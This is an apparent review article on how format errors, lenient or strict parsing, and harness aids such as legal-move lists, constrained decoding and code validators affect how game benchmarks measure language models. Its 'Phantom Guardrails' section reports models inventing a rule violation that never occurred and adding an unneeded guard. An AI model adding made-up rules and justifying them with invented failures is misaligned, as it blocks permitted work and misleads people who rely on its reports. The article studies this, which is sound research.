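In the earlier example, one model finishes 90% of its games and wins 40% of those, while another finishes 40% and wins 90% of those. Against opponents that never forfeit, each wins 36% of its games. If a user can freely restart a failed game until one finishes, the second model is much better, because it has a 90% chance of winning the finished game, compared with 40% for the first. The first is better if a forfeit does more harm than an ordinary loss, for example because a failed run blocks other work. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a forfeit $-d$, the first model is worth $0.36 - 0.1d$ per game and the second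 $0.36 - 0.6d$, so the first is better for any positive $d$.

Some evaluators may prefer to set a minimum completion rate and rank the models that reach it by conditional win rate, similar to the screening phase in Kolasani and colleagues' chess benchmark. But choosing the minimum is also a judgement. At 50%, only the first of these two models would qualify, while at 30% both would, and the second would rank higher.

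## Whether the play behind a format error is sound

How well strict scoring or repair measures skill depends on whether the model had chosen a good move when it wrote an unreadable reply. If it had found a good move but wrote it badly, a forfeit hides its skill. If it had already lost track of the game, a repaired reply will contain a bad move, and a lenient harness may even supply a better move than the model chose.

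*MINDGAMES* defines a format error as output that the engine could not parse "regardless of its strategic content". The phrase means only that the engine never assessed the model's strategy, so the competition's error counts don't show whether the play was excellent, poor or absent.

### Causes of format errors

An unreadable reply can have several causes, and some are much better evidence about the model's play than others. Most of the examples below are invented.

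| Cause | Example | Play behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Move buried in prose | "I'll split evenly: seven, seven and six." | Intact |
| Wrong notation | e2e4 where the harness requires e4 | Intact |
| Format forgotten during a long game | "I vote for Player 3" where the engine requires [3] | Usually intact |
| Fault in the prompt or the server | 'A7 B7 C6', with quotation marks copied from the prompt | Usually intact |
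| Reply cut off at the length limit | "If the knight takes on e5, then Black can" | Unknown |
| Repetitive loop | Requests for the board, the legal moves, the board again | No move to judge |
| Outdated picture of the game | A vote for a player who is already out | Poor |

How often a good move is rejected for its notation depends on the parser. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* used a parser that accepts standard chess notation, pairs of squares such as e2e4, and mixtures such as g4xg7, but rejects illegal and ambiguous moves. With a parser like that, wrong notation should cause few failures, and those that remain are more likely to reflect the model's difficulty with the position.

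Reasoning models normally end their reasoning with a special marker, and the software treats whatever follows as the answer. If the marker is missing or appears twice, the software may be unable to distinguish the model's final move from others mentioned in its reasoning. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested such models on simple questions rather than games and found frequent format errors. It distinguishes 12 types of reply, some of them "readable but malformed", and gives each model a strict and a lenient score. The gap between the two scores shows how many right answers a strict parser would miss.

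A model can forget the format only if the instructions are far back in the conversation. Kolasani and colleagues started a new conversation for every chess move, so the 123 unreadable replies per 1,000 moves in their tests must have other causes. Judging from the transcripts, the models seem to have filled their replies with commentary and failed to recognise what kind of answer the prompt required. Such a reply may not contain a move.

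Some errors start in the prompt. In Kolasani and colleagues' prompt, the model plays Black, but the sample move is e2e4, an opening move for White. A model that copies it on its first turn makes an illegal move. The Secret Mafia prompt specifies the form [Player X] for night votes but lists the valid targets as [0], [1], [3] and [4]. A parser that accepted only one of these forms would count a reasonable vote in the other form as a format error.

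A change of prompt can also cause errors in a model that normally makes none. At its low reasoning setting, o4-mini had no instruction failures in 74 games against the random opponent. But when Kolasani and colleagues used it to combine other models' proposed replies and prompted it to evaluate them critically, it commented on their quality and gave no valid action.

The software that runs a model may matter too. Kolasani and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, both through the hosting company Groq and as a compressed 8-bit copy. The hosted version lost all 30 games because it made too many wrong actions, while the compressed copy finished five of 30. The difference could be due to chance, but testing only one version of an open model cannot rule out such an effect.

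Server faults can also be hard to tell apart from failures of play. Kolasani and colleagues mostly blame OpenAI's servers for the timeouts in their engine games, but they suspect that some positions caused the model itself to fail, much as other positions led models to invent moves.

### Right facts in the wrong brackets

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) contains one of the clearest examples of sound reasoning behind unreadable output. Four models received the rules of 35 games in a formal language and had to work out legal actions and future states. A state is a set of facts such as (score blue 5), meaning blue has five points. One reply instead contained score (blue, 5). The parser tolerated different separators but not misplaced brackets, so the whole state scored zero.

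In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall, repeatedly wrote invalid syntax although it had identified all the relevant facts. Its scores support this account. Świechowski and colleagues asked models to predict the state after five moves, and measured how often each model got the state exactly right and how much its facts overlapped with the correct ones on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30% on both measures. An exact answer has an overlap of 100%, so the two figures can match only if every other answer had an overlap of zero.

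A model that misjudges the position normally still gets some facts right. Llama 3.3 70B never produced the exact state in this task, but its average overlap was 43%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's zeros therefore seem to come from unreadable answers. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% on both measures, so a reader who saw only these results would probably misjudge which model understood the game better.

Świechowski and colleagues also suggest that the 30% could arise because complex interactions in the game amplify early mistakes. This explanation fits the scores less well, because amplified mistakes should still leave some correct facts.

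Format errors can greatly lower a model's score in one game while hardly affecting its overall score. If all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreadable answers in this task were right, its score for the game would rise from 30% to 100%, but its average over the 35 games would rise only from 73.4% to 75.4%.

The two Gemini models also made mistakes that no parser could repair. In battlebrushes, they sometimes proposed diagonal moves, although the rules allow movement in only four directions. The rule for legal moves refers to a separate definition of "adjacent", and Świechowski and colleagues suspect that this extra step caused the error. In two small versions of checkers, the models kept facts about white squares that should have disappeared after the first move.

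The description of a trading game called farmers omits two rules that common sense would suggest, under which a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any other kind they hold. The models applied these rules anyway. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the missing rules. Its answers about the game fit the rules the designers probably intended, but were wrong under the rules in the prompt.

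### When retries occur in chess

The retries in Game Arena's chess games suggest a closer link between invalid output and weak play. Retries were rare for the best models and frequent for the weakest, mostly late in the game. Models in the middle, such as Grok 4 and o3, needed about 0.5 to 1.7 retries per game.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared this pattern with evaluations by Stockfish, a strong chess program, which they converted into estimated chances of winning. The models were roughly level in the opening, but the weaker ones fell steadily behind in the middle of the game. Their invalid moves became more common over the same period.

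The number of retries a model needed also varied with the strength of its opponent. The notation is the same against every opponent, so a model that didn't know it should have about the same trouble against all of them. More likely, some opponents created positions the model could not follow.

An error late in a game can still be a format error. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, and the model must name that piece by writing something like e8=Q. This rarely happens early in a game, so a model that leaves off the "=Q" will usually make that mistake late, and the move itself may be excellent. The published counts combine illegal and misformatted moves, so they don't show how often models make this mistake.

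Memorised openings could also explain why so few errors occur early. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second version of the test, which started games from 20 popular openings. But each opening was only one move per side, so the models could still rely on memorised lines. Starting from unusual middlegame positions would be a better test. If errors were common from the first move, the difficulty of the position would be the likely cause.

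An evaluator could also use Stockfish's evaluations to estimate how much a model loses by forfeiting. A model that forfeits with a 5% chance of winning loses about 0.05 of a win on average, while one that forfeits with a 90% chance loses about 0.9. The evaluator could publish this figure for every forfeit without having to work out what the model meant to play.

### What counts as a format error in Secret Mafia

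In Secret Mafia, even the label "format error" is doubtful. *MINDGAMES* suggests that the models relied on outdated information. If so, many of the errors it classifies as unparseable were readable votes for players who were already out of the game.

The classification must have involved further sorting, because the format-error share of 79.7% corresponds to 354 of the 444 failures in Stage II, which is fewer than the 399 "invalid moves". If the 45 attempts to protect an eliminated player all count as rule violations, 45 of the invalid moves must too. *MINDGAMES* doesn't explain how it separated those 45 invalid moves from the other 354.

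It is also unclear whether outdated information caused most of the errors. *MINDGAMES* links the problem to language models' known difficulty with long texts. But the Stage II games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to 12 for a normal game. After so few turns, the history is still short and few players have left.

The sample prompt for a mafia player's night vote also lists the valid targets. If a model votes for a dead player on such a turn, the latest message it received listed the valid targets, so it has not simply forgotten something from much earlier. Confusion between the two ways of writing a vote could explain early failures at least as well, and the choice of target might then have been sensible.

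A researcher could settle this with the competition's released logs, which contain the exact text of every invalid action. They could count how many of the 354 invalid actions contain a readable vote for an unavailable player, how many contain a vote in the wrong form, and how many contain no vote at all. Only votes in the wrong form would be evidence of good play behind the errors.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

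A public dispute in 2025 raised the same question about replies that are too long to finish. That June, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that become harder in small steps. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N-1$ moves.

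The models had to write out the whole solution. Beyond a certain number of disks, their accuracy collapsed and their replies became shorter. The Apple team took this as a sign of fundamental limits in the models' reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that lists the model Claude Opus as first author, argued that the test counted limits on output as failures of reasoning. A model that knows the method may stop because the full list of moves is too long. Lawsen also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, so no model could pass them.

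The limit on reply length could plausibly explain failures on tall Tower of Hanoi stacks but not on short ones. Suppose each move takes about ten tokens and a reply can contain 64,000. A thirteen-disk solution needs 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, which is too long. An eight-disk solution needs only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested the objection by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in short stages, so that no single reply had to be long. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, which suggests output limits were only part of the problem. The critics were right about River Crossing, where the model solved even very large versions once the researchers removed the impossible ones.

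Correctly formatted replies can also contain bad play. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi solution by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in which the first 22 moves are correct. On move 23, the model puts disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continues with invalid moves and reports after move 63 that all the disks have reached the target. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six. A parser could read this reply without trouble, even though the model was no longer tracking the positions of the disks correctly.

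Later tests gave models the method, to separate knowing what to do from carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) used ten disks with shuffled labels, so that models could not recite a memorised solution. The prompt told models to find the right disk for each move by writing the move number in binary and looking for the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third disk moves. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, in a pattern that matched small random errors accumulating rather than reasoning suddenly failing. If each move has a 0.1% chance of error, a model will complete 127 moves without a mistake about 88% of the time, but 1,023 moves only about 36% of the time.

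How a puzzle represents its pieces can influence which errors occur. *LEAD* (2026) compared the Tower of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, in which two colours of checkers swap places along a row. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most errors were wrong choices of move. In Checkers Jumping, most were mistakes in carrying out the move, typically miscopying a long run of checkers of the same colour. *LEAD* suggests numbering the checkers to prevent this. A model can therefore choose a good move but update the board wrongly, and its next decision will then start from a false position.

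*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this separation furthest. The researchers had GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the method, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For each step, the system collected answers until one led every other by three votes. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, a lead of $k$ votes selects the right one with probability

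$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and $k=3$, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

This result weakens the claim that the puzzle is beyond such models, and it also provides some of the best evidence against repairing misformatted replies. In early trials, the researchers used a parser that corrected common formatting errors. They noticed that a model that broke the format was more likely to have become confused while working out its answer. For the full run, they discarded misformatted replies and asked again. They also discarded replies of more than 750 tokens, because the error rate was about 10% for replies longer than roughly 700 tokens and about 0.1% for shorter ones.

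They then compared the two parsers by counting the steps on which both of the first two answers were wrong. If errors were independent, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about one such step in the whole puzzle, since $1{,}048{,}575 \times 0.001^2 \approx 1$. The actual number was much higher when the system allowed long replies, though discarding misformatted replies instead of repairing them reduced it.

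These counts show that repaired replies added errors, but not how many of the repaired replies were wrong, so most could still have been right. The task also required the model to write out the full position after its move, so some format errors may have come from the model losing track of the disks. In a game such as Colonel Blotto, where the reply is only three numbers, a missing bracket is probably a much weaker sign of confusion.

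### Testing the recovered moves

The most direct test of whether the play was sound is to recover the intended moves, grade them with a game-playing program, and compare their grades with those of the same model's valid moves. Nobody appears to have published this comparison in full, but three results come close.

The moves that Alrashed and colleagues' lenient parser recovered were probably better than random ones, but they could still be worse than the model's usual play.

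The results for o3 in *ChessArena* allow a rough estimate of how good the moves in its unreadable replies were. Its rate of top moves was 78.6% in the mode where 51.1% of replies were unreadable and 77.2% in the mode where only 7.4% were. If the second mode simply made more of the same replies readable, about 76% of the additional moves must have been top moves to produce the 77.2% average, almost the same rate as for the rest. The two modes may differ in other ways, but if unreadable replies had mostly contained bad moves, the average should have dropped noticeably.

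Kolasani and colleagues' combined systems provide similar evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against the random opponent, Gemini scored 41.9% alone in one set of games and 53.0% in another. When Gemini and two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini each proposed a reply and another model wrote the final one, the system scored 78.9%. That is close to the 76% Gemini scored in the games it finished on its own, and far above the scores of GPT-4.1 (43.8%) and GPT-4.1 Mini (30.4%) alone, so Gemini probably supplied many of the good moves. But the final model could choose among three proposals, so the result doesn't show what Gemini had proposed in the cases where its own reply would have failed. The combined system with DeepSeek-R1 did not match DeepSeek-R1's own record in completed games.

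A full test in chess could work as follows:

1. Collect a model's unreadable replies, together with the positions in which they occurred.
2. Ask two people who cannot see the board to write down the move that the model settled on, or "none".
3. Have Stockfish grade every recovered move that is legal. Count illegal moves and replies without a move separately.
4. Compare the grades with those of the same model's valid moves in similar positions, for example at the same stage of the game and with similar chances of winning.

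The last step matters because invalid moves tend to come in difficult positions, where even a careful player does worse. *ChessArena* already has a suitable measure. For a position $s$ with $M$ legal moves, let $Q(s,m)$ be the player's estimated chance of winning after move $m$. The advantage of a move over the average legal move is

$$A(s,m)=Q(s,m)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}Q(s,m_j).$$

If recovered moves have about the same average advantage as valid ones, the format errors concealed sound play. If their advantage is close to zero, the model did no better than choosing legal moves at random. *ChessArena* sets $Q$ to zero for illegal moves, which makes sense for a score, but in this test unreadable replies must not be counted as illegal moves before someone has recovered the move.

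The share of replies marked "none" matters just as much. Even if the recovered moves are excellent, repair can help very little when only one unreadable reply in ten contains a move. The evaluator could reduce the guesswork by asking for every move in two notations, as *Disentangling generalization and memorization* did. When one is unreadable, the other often shows the intended move.

The test would not need to be very large. Detecting a drop in the rate of top moves from 77% to 67% with 80% power would require about 310 recovered moves and 310 valid ones. At the average rate of unreadable replies in Kolasani and colleagues' tests, about 2,500 moves would produce 310 such replies, but more would be needed if many of those replies contained no move.

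Colonel Blotto would be even easier to test, since it needs no chess program. Both commanders choose their allocations in secret, so a researcher could play a recovered allocation against the opponent's logged choice for the same round, or against the opponent's choices in other rounds if that choice is missing. The competition's logs include 929 games with unreadable input across the two stages. Odyssean's model accounts for most of the Stage II cases, so the researcher should compare each agent's recovered allocations with its own valid ones before averaging across agents.

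## Whether a helpful harness still measures the model

An evaluator who wants to see a model's skill can prevent invalid actions instead of repairing them afterwards. The harness can show the model the current board before each move, block text that breaks the required syntax, or run a program that checks each move. This usually lets more games finish, but if the software makes some of the decisions, the score reflects the harness as much as the model.

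### Showing the model the board

The mildest aid is information. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, tested how much it matters in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They collected 119 endgames in which one side can force checkmate, and had 12 models play that side against a strong Xiangqi program. Each model played every endgame three times in each of two settings, for a total of 8,568 games:

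- In the sighted setting, the harness showed the board and the legal moves after every move. The model could also try out a line of moves on a copy of the board.
- In the restricted setting, the harness showed the board only once, at the start. After that it reported moves, captures and checks, and the model had to keep track of the position itself.

| Outcome | Sighted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
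| Lost after too many invalid actions | 12 | 1,178 |
| Lost because replies contained no command | 105 | 6 |
| Both kinds of loss, as a share of 4,284 games | 2.7% | 27.6% |
| Won | 178 | 78 |

The extra information almost eliminated losses from invalid actions, most of which were probably illegal moves, but losses from missing commands, which are format errors, became more common. Qwen 3.7 Max accounts for 91 of the 117 sighted losses in the first two rows. It lost 25.5% of its sighted games in these ways but only 3.4% of its restricted games. The sighted setting offers more commands, which may have given the model more chances to stop without choosing a move.

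The 27.6% figure for the restricted setting partly reflects a misleading prompt. The prompt described the standard opening position, but the first message showed an endgame. Of the 3,304 moves that the harness rejected on the first turn, 70.5% would have been legal only from the standard opening. Many models apparently chose moves based on the position described in the prompt rather than the one on the board. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 together forfeited 623 games before making a move, more than half of all losses from invalid actions and missing commands in the restricted setting.

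Chai and colleagues ran a further test with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the missing information. They kept the prompt nearly the same and switched two kinds of help on and off: the board updates, which include the legal moves, and the commands for viewing the board, listing legal moves and trying out lines. The models played only endgames they had won at least once in the sighted setting.

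| Board updates | Commands | Gemini 3.1 Pro wins | GPT-5.5 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Yes | No | 33.3% | 25.4% |
| No | Yes | 35.0% | 34.9% |
| No | No | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| Original restricted setting | | 20.0% | 9.5% |

With a suitable prompt, the two models won almost as often without either kind of help as with both. Most of the drop in their wins therefore came from the restricted setting's prompt and feedback rather than from the missing board. The harness rejected more of their moves without help (6.9% instead of 1.7% for Gemini, and 3.6% instead of 0.3% for GPT-5.5), but the models usually recovered. Both models rarely forfeited even in the original restricted setting, so this test can't show how much a better prompt would have helped the weaker models.

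The command for trying out lines helped without suggesting any moves. A model had to supply both its own moves and the opponent's replies, and the software reported only whether they were legal and what position resulted. When the harness showed the board every turn, each model's result fell by about 15 percentage points if the commands were removed, although only GPT-5.5's drop was statistically significant. The models barely used the other two commands in that setting, so losing the command for trying out lines probably caused the drop. The command couldn't show how the opponent would actually reply. When a model played the first move of a legal line it had tried, the opponent's reply differed from the one the model had assumed about half the time.

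In sighted games, where models had full information, they failed mostly because they played badly, so a more tolerant parser would have changed very little. Of the 4,106 sighted games that models did not win, 76% ended with the model's side checkmated or without a legal move, and another 18% ended in resignation. The models chose the Xiangqi program's preferred first move in 26.1% of sighted games, compared with 3.3% expected by chance, but they won only 13.9% of those games.

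### Listing the legal moves

A list of legal moves gives a model more help than a view of the board, because the model no longer has to work out which moves the rules allow. *ChessArena* tested this on 1,000 chess positions, with and without a list. A top move is one of Stockfish's three best moves, and an illegal move counts as a miss.

| Model | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Top move, no list | Top move, with list |
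|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 97.5% | 29.3% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 99.6% | 18.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 96.2% | 2.1% | 13.4% |

The list made nearly all moves legal, but the three strongest models in the table found fewer top moves with it. Each drop is small enough to be chance. Still, the list turned more than a quarter of GPT-4.1's replies from illegal to legal, which should have added some top moves if the model could play those positions well. GPT-4.1 seems to have replaced its illegal moves mostly with mediocre ones.

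With a list of legal moves, Qwen3-8B's share of legal moves rose from about 10% to 96%, but it found top moves slightly less often than random choice from the list, which found one 14.8% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at completed games would see a large improvement and miss that the model was no better than chance at choosing good moves.

In full games, the list raised ratings by preventing forfeits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating was 1616 without the list and 1819 with it. By the Elo formula, a player with that lead is expected to win about 76% of the points. GPT-4.1 gained 63 points. DeepSeek-V3 gained 71, which moved it from just below the random player to just above it. The margins of error overlap in all three cases, so the exact gains are uncertain.

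Kolasani and colleagues varied the help that models received in games against a random opponent, using two reasoning models at low effort. In the standard version, a model must request the board and the legal moves. The scores count a draw as half a win.

| Version | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| No legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
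| Board written in one-line code | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Earlier moves included | 75.0% | 76.7% |

Removing the list lowered Grok 3 Mini's score but not o4-mini's. With only 30 games per version, o4-mini's higher score without the list could be chance, but its improvement when the prompt already contained everything probably isn't. The model could have requested all of that information in the standard version, so having to ask seems to have lowered its score by more than 20 points.

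o4-mini gained these points by turning draws into wins, apparently with help from the simpler interface. In its standard games at this setting, it had no instruction failures for that interface to prevent, and random opponents never checkmated a reasoning model, so the points it lost came from draws. The harness can therefore affect how well a model plays even when every reply is valid, and counting format errors will not reveal this effect.

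### Blocking invalid text

Constrained decoding works on the model's output rather than its input. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding first sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, which is called masking. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, which is called renormalising. If $V$ is the set of allowed tokens and $P(s)$ is the model's probability for token $s$, the new probability is

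$$P_C(s)=\frac{P(s)}{\sum_{s' \in V}P(s')}$$

for an allowed token and zero for any other.

Suppose a model playing Colonel Blotto has written "[A7 B7 C" and is about to write the last number. For simplicity, treat each number as one token and assume that only three continuations have any probability:

| Next token | Model alone | Grammar requires a number | Grammar also enforces the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
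| 6 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 7 | 30% | 37.5% | 0 |
| six | 20% | 0 | 0 |

A grammar here is a formal description of the text that the software will accept. The simpler grammar prevents the format error "six" but still allows 7, which would break the rules by bringing the total to 21 units. To prevent this, the grammar must account for the 14 units already allocated.

In Colonel Blotto, the budget is the same every round, so one grammar could cover all 1,771 legal allocations. The legal moves in chess change after every move, so a fixed grammar can enforce the notation but would accept Nf3 even when no knight can reach f3. To guarantee legality, the harness must get the legal moves from the engine and build a new grammar every turn.

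In Codenames, a clue can have the right syntax and still be illegal. The STARS team, which used constrained decoding in the NeurIPS competition, caused no forfeits in Colonel Blotto but still gave illegal clues in Codenames. A grammar can easily require one word and a number, but it can't block a clue that reveals a word on the current grid unless it is given the grid's words.

A grammar that enforces legality can also correct a model's mistakes. If a model has miscounted and is about to write [A7 B7 C7], the budget rule will probably turn this into [A7 B7 C6], a sensible allocation, and the game record won't show the arithmetic error. To measure how often a model would break the rules, an evaluator would have to log the probability of the tokens that the software blocked.

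### Whether a required format weakens reasoning

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether constrained decoding makes models reason worse. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) reviews the dispute. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models did worse when they had to reason inside JSON than when they could reason freely. *Say What You Mean*, a reply by dottxt the same year, argued that the comparison was unfair. Some later researchers blamed the way constraints distort the model's probabilities, while *The Format Tax* (Lee et al., 2026) mainly blamed the prompts that request a format.

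Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot hurt under certain conditions. Suppose that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, and that the grammar accepts the correct answer $Y^*$. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ along that answer. Then

$$P_C(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^*),$$

because each $Z_t$ is at most one. In the Colonel Blotto example, if 6 is the right number, its probability rises from 50% to 62.5% with the simpler grammar. The proof applies only to the final answer. If the grammar also covers the reasoning, it could block the steps that would have led the model to the right answer.

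The experiments support the proof. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Each model first reasoned freely, and another model then extracted the answer, with or without constraints. Constraints raised the accuracy of all six models by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. The grammar required exactly four letters, and this hint may explain part of the gain. Across the tests, limiting the range of answers helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone. A grammar that accepts only legal moves gives a game-playing model the same kind of hint.

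Reasoning inside JSON lowered one model's score and raised another's. Qwen3.5-9B scored 77% on this task when it reasoned inside JSON and 89.9% when it reasoned freely before a constrained answer. Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% with JSON reasoning and 72.4% with free reasoning.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found much larger costs in very small models. Three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters answered simple questions about arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. One version of the test only asked for JSON in the prompt, and the other enforced it with constrained decoding:

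| Measure | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answer, whatever the format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in a usable format | 12.0% | 11.0% |

The measured effect of constrained decoding on accuracy depends on how the evaluator scores replies in an invalid format. Under strict scoring, constrained and unconstrained models are almost equally accurate, because the unconstrained models often give a correct answer in an invalid format. If the evaluator repairs the format, the unconstrained models are almost twice as accurate as the constrained ones. A researcher who saw only the share of valid replies would miss this difference and conclude that constrained decoding had solved the problem.

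Ray also asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, with and without software that enforced the format. All the replies were valid in both cases, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Nearly all of the additional errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking alone should not cause a drop like this. If the model's unconstrained replies were already valid and the grammar accepted them as written, there would have been almost nothing to mask. More likely, the prompts differed, or the grammar accepted fewer layouts than the validity check did. For example, it might have required the fields in a different order. This would reconcile the result with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, but anyone who used that grammar would still see the drop.

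Both papers support some form of letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that does this within a single reply and adds fewer than 15 tokens. In a game, the model could discuss the position in ordinary prose before the grammar constrains its move. Neither paper tested games, and the largest model in either had 32 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit for leading models in long games is unknown.

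### Code that checks the moves

A validator is a program that checks whether a proposed move is legal before the harness sends it to the engine. Programmers usually write one by hand for each game. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a language model write it instead. They were motivated by a Kaggle chess contest in which illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses.

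They used Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to write two functions, one that proposes a move and one that judges whether a move is legal. The model improved the code in rounds:

1. The code played the game in ten parallel copies, for up to 1,000 steps. Play stopped if the code crashed or made an illegal move.
2. The software collected up to five failed steps with their error messages.
3. The model revised the code. If the checking function had accepted an illegal move, the model revised both functions. If the checker had correctly rejected the move, only the proposing function needed work.
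4. A search procedure decided which version of the code to improve next. It balanced promising versions against less tested ones, and continued until every move was legal or time ran out.

The researchers removed lists of available moves from the games' prompts so the code couldn't copy them. For the 32 games used in later matches, learning took an average of 14.5 rounds. The finished code made only legal moves in test runs of all 145 games. Those games include many variants, such as nine versions of the number puzzle 2048. They exclude games that use free-form text, among them Mafia and Codenames, whose counterparts in the NeurIPS competition had the highest failure rates.

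Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed each move and the validator checked it. If the move was illegal, the harness prompted the model again with a warning. With this help, Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games, while Pro won 38.2%. Against an unaided copy of itself, Flash won 64.8%.

The match between the two copies better measures the validator's value, because both sides use the same model. The result against Gemini 2.5 Pro reflects both the difference between the models and the help that only one of them received. Some of the smaller model's wins may have come from illegal moves by its unaided opponent. To learn which model chooses better moves, an evaluator would have to give both a validator.

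A validator can also get a perfect legality score while rejecting some legal moves, because the test measured only whether the code's moves were legal. A chess validator that wrongly rejected castling could still score 100%, while preventing the model from ever castling. Checking for this would require comparing the validator's outputs with the engine's on a large set of legal moves.

### Fixes for failures that never happened

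Automated repair can add rules that the game doesn't have. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to improve the harness for a simple board game. Each model read game records and chose from a menu of fixes, including a guard against a "special-rule violation". The only such violation was illegal castling, which never occurred in the main test, where every move in the records was legal and labeled as legal.

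When the records had no noticeable pattern, none of the 60 runs added the guard. When some games happened to repeat a square, 15 of 60 runs added it, and the models invented a violation to justify it. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of those 15, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how a typical model behaves. The models also recognised real violations, adding the guard in all 60 runs when the records contained illegal castling.

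Further tests identified three conditions for these invented violations. The pattern had to resemble a familiar rule, such as chess's rule about repeated positions. The prompt had to suggest that there were failures to fix and leave open whether the game had other rules. Removing any one condition, for example by stating that the list of rules was complete, reduced the number of invented violations to zero.

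In a repair process that only adds fixes, even rare mistakes accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that models added the unnecessary guard in about 5% of rounds. At that rate, the chance that the harness contains the guard is about 19% after four rounds, close to the 11 cases they found in 60 runs (18%). After 20 rounds, it would be about 64%.

The invented guard had no effect on play in this experiment, because it blocked only a violation that never happened. In a real evaluation, a similar mistake, such as a guard that treats every repeated square as an error, would block legal moves and make the model appear to play worse for no visible reason. The guard might also make the model look more reliable by catching "errors" that no engine would have penalised.

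Wang and colleagues solved this by accepting a fix only if it stopped a failure confirmed against the game's own rules. With this requirement, every run still added the two needed fixes, and none added the unnecessary guard. AutoHarness is partly protected in the same way, because it revises its code in response to failures in the actual game. But an overly strict validator doesn't cause illegal moves, so this process could leave it in place.

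### Where help becomes play

Validators let the model choose its move, but the same techniques can produce code that chooses the move instead. *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) describes several ways to divide the work between a model and code. The table lists these with the other aids, from weakest to strongest.

| Aid | Software's part during the game | Model's part during the game |
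|---|---|---|
| Board updates | Keeps track of the position | Finds and chooses a legal move |
| Validator | Rejects illegal moves | Proposes moves until one is legal |
| List or grammar of legal moves | Finds every legal move | Chooses one |
| Filter | Selects some legal moves | Ranks the selection |
| Code that simulates the game, plus a search program | Tries out continuations and chooses | None |
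| Policy written in code | Chooses directly | None |

Lou and colleagues tested the last of these on 16 single-player games. Gemini 2.5 Flash revised its code for up to 256 rounds, this time using the game's reward as well as the legality of the moves. The finished program played without calling any language model. It earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting and 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite its higher average, the program did better than GPT-5.2 in only three games, did worse in five and tied in eight.

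This result is evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash can write a good game-playing program when it gets many rounds of feedback. It does not show how well the model would choose moves itself. GPT-5.2 had no comparable chance to practise, so the scores compare a program developed for each game with a general model that chose its moves as it played.

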